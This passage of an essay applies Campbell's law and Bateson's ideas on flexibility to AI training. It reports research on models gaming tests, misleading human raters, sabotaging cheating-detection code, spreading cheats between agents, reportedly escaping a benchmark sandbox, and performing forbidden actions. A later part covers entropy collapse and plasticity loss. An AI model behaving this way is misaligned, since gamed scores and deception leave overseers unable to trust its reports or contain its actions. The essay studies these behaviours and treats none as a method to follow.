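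Measured rates of cheating depend heavily on how testers look for it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs individually. With ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so models solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. Cheating inflated some models' results as much as fivefold. An earlier review by the US standards agency, NIST, had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark. That figure is a share of logs rather than of passes, and it comes from different models and conditions. NIST also used old records collected for other purposes, and warned that its review tool could have missed cases. It called one common kind of cheating "solution contamination", in which an agent gets the answer from information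 it was not meant to have.

Ordinary users also encounter this behaviour. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 (6.0%) as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests, while 1,566 concerned agents that did more than they were asked to do. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they cannot show how often such behaviour occurs because there is no count of the uses that went well. They do suggest that most of what annoys users is not an attempt to raise a score.

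### Damage to the judges

When the indicator is human approval, Campbell's first law can hold even if the raters have no stake and do their best. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) used human preferences to train models to answer questions about a long text and solve programming problems. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was right, and compared these verdicts with the known solutions.

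After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people approved more of their answers. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. This happened because training had made the wrong answers more convincing, rather than because the raters had become less able. Some wrong answers, for example, included selected or invented evidence, and some of the faulty programs passed the simple tests that raters thought to run.

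This is overoptimization against human judgment used as a proxy, like the robot hand's fake grasps. It is worse than an ordinary error in a reward model because people are normally the ones who would notice the error. Raters with more time would presumably have caught more of the wrong answers, so the size of the effect applies to hurried judgments like those in the study, though many commercial ratings are also hurried.

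AI judges have a similar weakness. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that narrate a plan and politely confirm a booking they never made. A generic AI judge passed 17.3% of the failed attempts at customer-service tasks.

### Damage to the model

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) that a model's cheating on programming tests can have more serious consequences than a failure to learn some programming, which is all that Campbell's second law might lead one to expect.

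Researchers at an AI company first gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from the company's real training in which those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to do worse on tests of conduct unrelated to passing programming tests. When asked to work on software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the software in 12% of runs. Further training on human ratings made its behaviour in conversation look good again, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

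One surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The harm therefore came less from the cheating itself than from what it implied about the model. A model that cheats against its instructions seems to learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, while one that cheats with permission does not. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does, because the researchers told the model about the cheats and chose tasks where they would work. In August 2026 Anthropic published further research with the same general conclusion, which Faisal summarizes as cheating in training leading to more serious misalignment later.

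Cheating can also spread without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six leading models, using 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could read one another's submissions. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, although agents of this kind rarely cheated when working alone.

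The habit carried over to new problems. When given a new task with an empty record, 70% of the agents who had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated, compared with 32% of those who had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Campbell wrote about officials and teachers who respond separately to the same pressure. Among these agents, the pressure also passes from one to the next, so a measure that initially leads a few agents to cheat can end up corrupting the work of many others.

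In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company outside the test that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

### Does a model have a stake?

Unlike the people in Campbell's cases, a training algorithm has no motives. It makes high-scoring outputs more frequent, including any that are cheats. On this *selection* reading, a cheat is like the flawed but impressive answers in the three-kind example, and calling the effect Campbell's Law instead of Goodhart's Law would add only a tone of moral disapproval.

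The rival *incentive* reading starts from what trained models do. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a forbidden action in AISI's tests and then carried it out anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. These models represent the task, the rule and how somebody will check the result, and they choose their actions based partly on all three, which makes them much more like a contractor in Texarkana than an item in a list of possible answers.

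The readings lead to different predictions. If cheating is a fixed habit left over from training, it should continue where it no longer helps, and closing one loophole should end it. If a model is responding to incentives, it should cheat less when cheating is likely to fail, and closing one loophole should make it switch to another method.

The evidence is divided on whether machine-learning systems respond to incentives as people do. In Kouremetis's study, warnings greatly reduced cheating and changed its form, from looking up solutions online to probing the testing system. Campbell's police and teachers behaved in the same way. But in four of the 22 models, a warning increased cheating, which is hard to explain as a response to a threat. Vaid's experiments are stronger evidence against the incentive reading. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record showed it had been rejected, though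 they copied accepted cheats more often, so the outcome did make some difference.

A model also usually gains nothing from a test result, because no training follows. It may behave as if the score mattered because training preserved behaviour that scored highly. John and colleagues made a similar point about embryos.

The most plausible account combines the two. Training has selected, among other habits, a general habit of working out what a grader will accept, and a capable model can apply this habit to new graders. The developers have a stake in the ordinary sense, because they have products to sell. The model searches for the easiest way to satisfy the measure, which people did in Campbell's cases. Because this search adapts, agents may find another way to cheat when a developer blocks one. In Gao's setting, by contrast, removing one flawed kind of answer solves the problem.

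### Which of Campbell's remedies work

Instructions and warnings against cheating have reduced it but not eliminated it. Kouremetis first added an instruction to solve each task legitimately, then a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest version. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

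Detecting cheating is not enough to stop it when agents work together. In one of Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, because the rejected work stayed on the record where other agents could read it. Removing that work might help, but a developer who removes every trace of cheating also loses the evidence that outside researchers would need.

Quinn and colleagues tried to improve the judge by revising its written criteria until its verdicts agreed better with the true outcomes of a set of labelled attempts. On new customer-service tasks, the share of failed attempts that it passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. Quinn and colleagues describe this as a reduction of roughly half, but it is a third, and the difference is only three cases. The judge's overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly.

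Campbell put most of his hope in outsiders, and this is the part of his thinking that machine learning has followed most closely. Singh and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena as he wanted his proposed institute to examine government studies. Gray Swan writes its own tests, publishes every result and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. This secrecy protects against leaked questions, the problem in Texarkana, but not against coaching, since a developer can still train a model on similar scenarios.

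Gray Swan's independence is also limited. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. There is no sign of collusion like that among Chicago's poll watchers, and the published data make collusion easier to check for.

It is too early to say whether outside testing reduces cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less often than Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But developers had released all of these models before the tracker appeared, so it cannot have caused the improvement. If buyers begin to choose models by their cheating rate, developers' revenue will depend on that rate, and Campbell's first law will apply to it too.

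Using several measures has worked better than Ridgway feared, at least for showing what a single ranking would leave out. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's on cheating but were among the strongest at resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads.

Public rankings of AI systems go against Campbell's advice not to evaluate individuals, because they attach each score to a named product from a named company. This makes the rankings useful to buyers but also gives companies a reason to game them.

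## What training uses up in a model

Public rankings and tests for cheating measure how a model behaves now. Bateson was concerned with how much a system can still change, and he warned that maximizing one variable uses up that capacity. For a model trained to raise a score, this could mean that training reduces whatever the score leaves out, or that it reduces the model's ability to learn something else later. A theorem supports the first claim under fairly clear conditions, while the evidence for the second comes from experiments whose results partly conflict.

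### What the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) sets out the 2020 model that Neth examined. In this model, an optimizer maximizes a proxy that rewards only some of the attributes people value. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so the ones the proxy leaves out end up at their minimum if the world settles into a fixed state.

Suppose that there are two attributes, *x* and *y*, that neither can fall below zero, and that

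*x* + *y* = 10.

Their value to people is *x*·*y*, so each is worthless without the other. A developer starts with little *x* and rewards *x* alone.

| *x* | *y* | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The reward helps at first because *x* is scarce. Value peaks at 25 when *x* and *y* are equal, and drops to 0 once the optimizer has turned all of *y* into *x*. The true score in Gao's experiment rose and fell similarly, but the proxy there made errors, while the proxy here measures *x* perfectly.

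People do not always end up worse off than they began, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that they will if two conditions hold. The first, as Neth pointed out, is that a missing attribute can fall far enough. If something kept *y* from falling below 4, the optimizer would stop at *x* = 6 with a value of 24, above the initial 16. The outcome here is worse than the start only if *y* can fall below 2. The second condition is, loosely, that pushing any attribute far enough leads to a state that is impossible or bad. This tends to hold when each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit or requires giving up more of the others. It fails if the value is *x* + *y*, because each lost unit of *y* is then replaced by a unit of *x* that is worth just as much.

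The result also depends on the shared constraint. Suppose that *x* and *y* had separate budgets of 10 each. Starting from *x* = 2 and *y* = 8, the optimizer could raise *x* to 10 without changing *y*, and the value would rise from 16 to 80. It would gain nothing by either lowering or protecting *y*, so *y* might still fall as a side effect, but this would no longer follow from the theorem.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If these two start at 1 and the others at 7, the value is 16. It would be 20 with all four at 5, but it ends at about 14, when diversity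 and well-being have fallen to 0. In the researchers' own calculations, value eventually fell below its starting point whichever pair of attributes they rewarded.

### How much of this is Bateson's argument

As in the library example, the maximized variable grows at the expense of others that share its resources. A more complete objective would solve this problem. An optimizer rewarded for *x*·*y* would go to 25 and stay there. But Bateson's argument can hold even when the objective includes everything people currently value.

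The difference is clearer in one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, which requires the optimizer to hold the missing attributes constant. They show that every gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain. Suppose that *x* + *y* can be at most 10, and that the developer starts with *x* = 2, *y* = 5 and 3 units unused. With *y* fixed at 5, *x* can rise to 5, which raises the value from 10 to 25 but uses up all the slack.

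In their model this does no lasting harm, because resources can move back without loss. Even from *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, a developer who corrects the proxy can get back to 25. Bateson thought that a change tends to become harder to reverse as other things come to depend on it. The theorem describes an incomplete objective. Even if the ability to change is one of the attributes missing from that objective, the theorem does not explain why it would be hard to restore.

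Their other main remedy is for people to watch the results and regularly change the proxy, rewarding whichever attributes matter most at the time. For this to work, the optimizer must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not stop them from changing its proxy. The remedy also assumes that the optimizer can still pursue a new objective efficiently after a long time on the old one. Experiments on trained models bear on that assumption.

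### Performance in exchange for entropy

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token it assigns a probability *p* to every possible choice. *Policy entropy* measures how widely the model spreads these probabilities:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, averaged over the tokens it writes.

If the model always has *k* equally likely choices, its entropy *H* is ln *k* and exp(*H*) is *k*, so exp(*H*) can be read as an effective number of choices. A model that always gives one token a probability of 1 has an entropy of 0 and one effective choice.

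Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems that a computer could check. Entropy fell quickly toward zero while performance rose and levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the entropy lost and 76% of the performance gained. The relationship closely followed

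*R* = −*a*·exp(*H*) + *b*,

where *R* is performance on test problems, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and its training data. Under this formula, each effective choice the model gives up buys the same gain, *a*. With *a* = 20 percentage points and *b* = 70%, for example:

| Entropy *H* | Effective choices | Performance *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 0.69 | 2 | 30% |
| 0.41 | 1.5 | 40% |
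| 0 | 1 | 50% |

Once entropy reaches zero, the model has none left to trade for performance, so performance cannot exceed *b* − *a*. Cui and colleagues also used the formula to predict, from the first 36 steps of training, how one family of models would perform over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of about 1 percentage point.

Entropy falls when training reinforces choices the model already favours, and rises when it reinforces rare ones. In ordinary training the favoured choices usually earn above-average reward, so entropy keeps falling. Because a few tokens have an outsized effect on entropy, Cui and colleagues developed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that restrain the updates on only those tokens. When entropy under ordinary training levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. KL-Cov also raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model from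 45.8% to 52.2%, and of a 7-billion-parameter model from 38.6% to 40.6%.

This success counts against the idea that a model must lose entropy to perform better. On the original curve, higher entropy means lower performance, but these models had more of both. The curve describes training in which nobody controls entropy, and it stopped holding with the same constants once somebody did, as happened with the old equations for the money supply. Cui and colleagues themselves say the law may not be universal, and *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) reports a 1-billion-parameter model that lost much of its entropy without a matching gain in performance.

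However, preserving entropy is not enough to improve a model. Cui and colleagues also tried rewarding entropy directly with a bonus. Small bonuses had little effect, a large one made the model's choices far too random, and the one that kept entropy steady did no better than the other runs. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that mathematical performance suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large.

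One explanation, from Yu, Li and Wu (2026) in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, is that entropy can fall because a model stops making certain errors, because it settles on one wording of a solution, or because it abandons all but one way of solving a problem. Only the last removes a real alternative. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six methods, and the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but its models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems on a standard mathematics test. In all 12 trained models, entropy was higher in failed answers than in successful ones. Much of the uncertainty that a low-entropy model lacks may therefore be of little use.

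Every trained model for which Yu and colleagues could report the measurement used a narrower range of correct strategies than it had before training. This is closer to a loss of flexibility in Bateson's sense than a fall in total entropy is. They ran each method only once at each model size, and they say the link between this loss and the number of problems a model can solve is exploratory.

### The range of problems a model can solve

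Researchers can look for lost alternatives by giving a model many attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* tries. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises its success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

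*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics and tested on both the training problems and new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
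|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the first 150 steps of training raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. A developer who stopped at step 150 would have kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the narrowing.

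The original model also solved 23 of the 30 problems in a difficult 2024 competition at least once, and a model trained from it solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses could inflate such counts, but Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in several tests and found at least one sound solution to most of the problems.

Lower entropy could explain the narrowing, since a more predictable model repeats itself. To test this, Yue and colleagues made the trained model's choices more random until its entropy matched the original model's. It then solved slightly more problems over many attempts, but still fewer than the original, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

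### Training that widened the range

Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this conclusion with 29 arithmetic word problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

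Other experiments found real gains. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model never fully solved in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model solved all of them. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that very long training runs discovered strategies the original model could not reach even with extensive sampling. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of training steps, the company's model stopped improving or even began to get worse.

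The range widens much more in some models than in others. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tests models on problems that their original versions could not solve in 1,024 attempts. One model trained by reinforcement learning solved 5% of these problems and another solved 21%. The range widened further in models that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, though differences in training make the comparison rough.

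Research suggests that the same training run can widen a model's range in one place and narrow it in another. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training. This alone is weak evidence, since a second set of 256 attempts might have solved a few without any training. But when the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its total pass@256 rose above the original model's. Updates on easier problems could lower it, and the declines tended to be larger the easier the problems were. The narrowing may thus come mainly from further practice on what a model can already do.

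*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes how learning hard problems makes a model forget some easy ones. The total number of problems it can solve can then fall, even though it has learned something new.

What a model can learn also depends on what it can already do. It learns from its successes, so a problem it never solves leaves nothing to reinforce. In synthetic tasks, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved only models that could already reach some complete solutions, and that knowing the separate steps was not enough. When the researchers taught a model to combine the steps, it occasionally reached a solution, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. A model's range at one stage can therefore limit what it can learn at the next, which is close to what Bateson meant by flexibility.

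### When narrowing is the purpose

Most people who ask a model a question want one good answer. If it used to give 20 different answers and 19 were wrong, losing those 19 is an improvement. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* describes an extreme case, in which a model trained only to be more certain, using a single problem without its solution and about ten updates, gets better at mathematics, logic and programming. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes some low-entropy runs as "productive sharpening" and advises developers to read entropy alongside test results.

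Whether the lost alternatives matter depends on how people use the model. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can let a model try hundreds of times and keep an attempt that works, so pass@256 matters more to her than pass@1. Someone who asks for medical advice cannot check 256 answers, but he may still lose something. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that greater entropy collapse was associated with a worse match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which would leave him with less warning when an answer is wrong.

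Bateson's acrobat also has to keep some things fixed, and narrower output is a problem in his sense only if it makes the model harder to change later. Pass@k alone cannot show whether it does, because a model with a narrow range of answers might still learn quickly when developers train it on something new.

### Models that are harder to retrain

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. Developers first train a language model to predict ordinary text (*pre-training*), then adjust it with a smaller, more specialized dataset (*fine-tuning*). The researchers fine-tuned saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, copies trained on more text did better. Afterwards, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was up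 to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on several standard tests, no better than a copy trained on half as much text.

To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training, and fine-tuning had a similar effect. Smaller fine-tuning adjustments caused less damage but could also leave the model less able to learn the new task. This closely resembles Bateson's account, because a system that had improved by its usual measure could tolerate less change. The experiments with small models also ruled out a rival explanation for the OLMo-1B results, which was that the saved copies had come from different points in a schedule that gradually shrinks the training updates.

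The effect did not appear in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but larger models may just take longer to show it. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) studied *loss of plasticity*, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. It found this decline in language models with more than 100 million parameters, even when the mixture of training text never changed. The paper tentatively concludes that larger size delays the problem, often for a long time, but does not prevent it.

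Researchers had already seen this in other kinds of network. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in sequence and found that the loss of plasticity could be severe. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that standard game-playing programs could lose the ability to learn when the games kept changing, and that using a different mathematical function inside the network reduced the problem. Because these networks faced many changing tasks, the results are evidence that prolonged training reduces plasticity, more than that maximizing one score does.

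In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) come closer to Bateson's claim about single variables. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, then on the new task of checking facts against several documents. Its accuracy on the new task fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step test. A copy without the mathematics training learned the task. But such a sudden drop may reflect an unstable training run more than a gradual loss of ability. A copy first trained on physics instead reached 19.9% on the new task.

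Tiwari and colleagues also tested a method that stores part of what the model learns in its written instructions, which are easy to replace, so that its parameters change less. A copy trained this way on mathematics then learned the new task about as well as the untrained copy, and one trained on physics reached 24.2%. Bateson's man on the mountain recovers his quick responses through slower, deeper changes to his body, whereas this method puts changes in the easily replaced instructions to leave the deeper part of the system uncommitted.

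Lost plasticity may also be recoverable. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained too long to imitate example answers often gains little from later reinforcement learning. Their procedure, Rejuvenation, restored much of the model's ability to improve while keeping useful habits from the earlier training.

### A copy that can be restored

A developer can save a copy of a model and return to it later, whereas an ecologist cannot restore a grassland to how it was before the cattle came. Springer's experiment depended on such copies. If a model trained on 3 trillion tokens proves too fragile, the version from 2.3 trillion is still available. For the model itself, this is a strong objection to Bateson's analogy, because developers can undo the loss with time and computing power.

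Restoring the old copy can still lose a lot, because it discards everything the model has learned since. In Tiwari's experiment, the untrained copy could learn to check facts, but it lacked the mathematics training. A developer who wants both skills has to train the old copy again, perhaps on both tasks together. They can do this only if they still have the data and have enough computing power. A saved copy also helps only if somebody notices the problem, and the ordinary score may not show it. For example, OLMo-1B kept improving on standard tests, and the problem appeared only after somebody fine-tuned it.

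The objection is weaker for the people and organizations around a model. Farmers in 1970 could still have learned how earlier generations grew crops without DDT, but by then factories, harvests and a larger population depended on it. Similarly, a company may write its software around a new model's behavior and dismiss the staff who used to do the work. Reloading last year's model would not bring those staff back, so the company would lack what Bateson called flexibility even if the developer had kept every version.

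### What a measure of flexibility would have to predict

Bateson gave no unit for flexibility, and none of these experiments supplies a general one. A useful measure would have to predict which of two models with the same score will learn more from a fixed amount of training on a new task, and which will lose more of its old skills in the process. Its predictions should also be better than those based only on how long each model has trained.

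Entropy is easy to measure, but a developer who used it as a target could raise it without restoring the range of solutions the model lost in training. Yue and colleagues raised entropy to its old level and did not recover the old range.

The gap between pass@1 and pass@*k* is more promising. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* treats it as a sign of whether reinforcement learning is likely to work, which fits the finding that a model needs some successes to learn from. But the gap is measured on familiar kinds of problems, so it may reveal little about an unfamiliar task.

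Springer's noise test doesn't require a new task. It resembles Holling's definition of resilience, since it measures how well a model withstands a disturbance of a given size. But a model could withstand noise well and still learn slowly. Distance from the original model is another possible measure, because the copies that had moved less in Tiwari's experiments learned better afterwards. Yue's result is a reason not to rely on distance alone, since penalizing it reduced the number of problems the model could solve.

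Researchers could compare these candidate measures by using each one to rank several models with equal scores, then training all the models on tasks chosen after the ranking.
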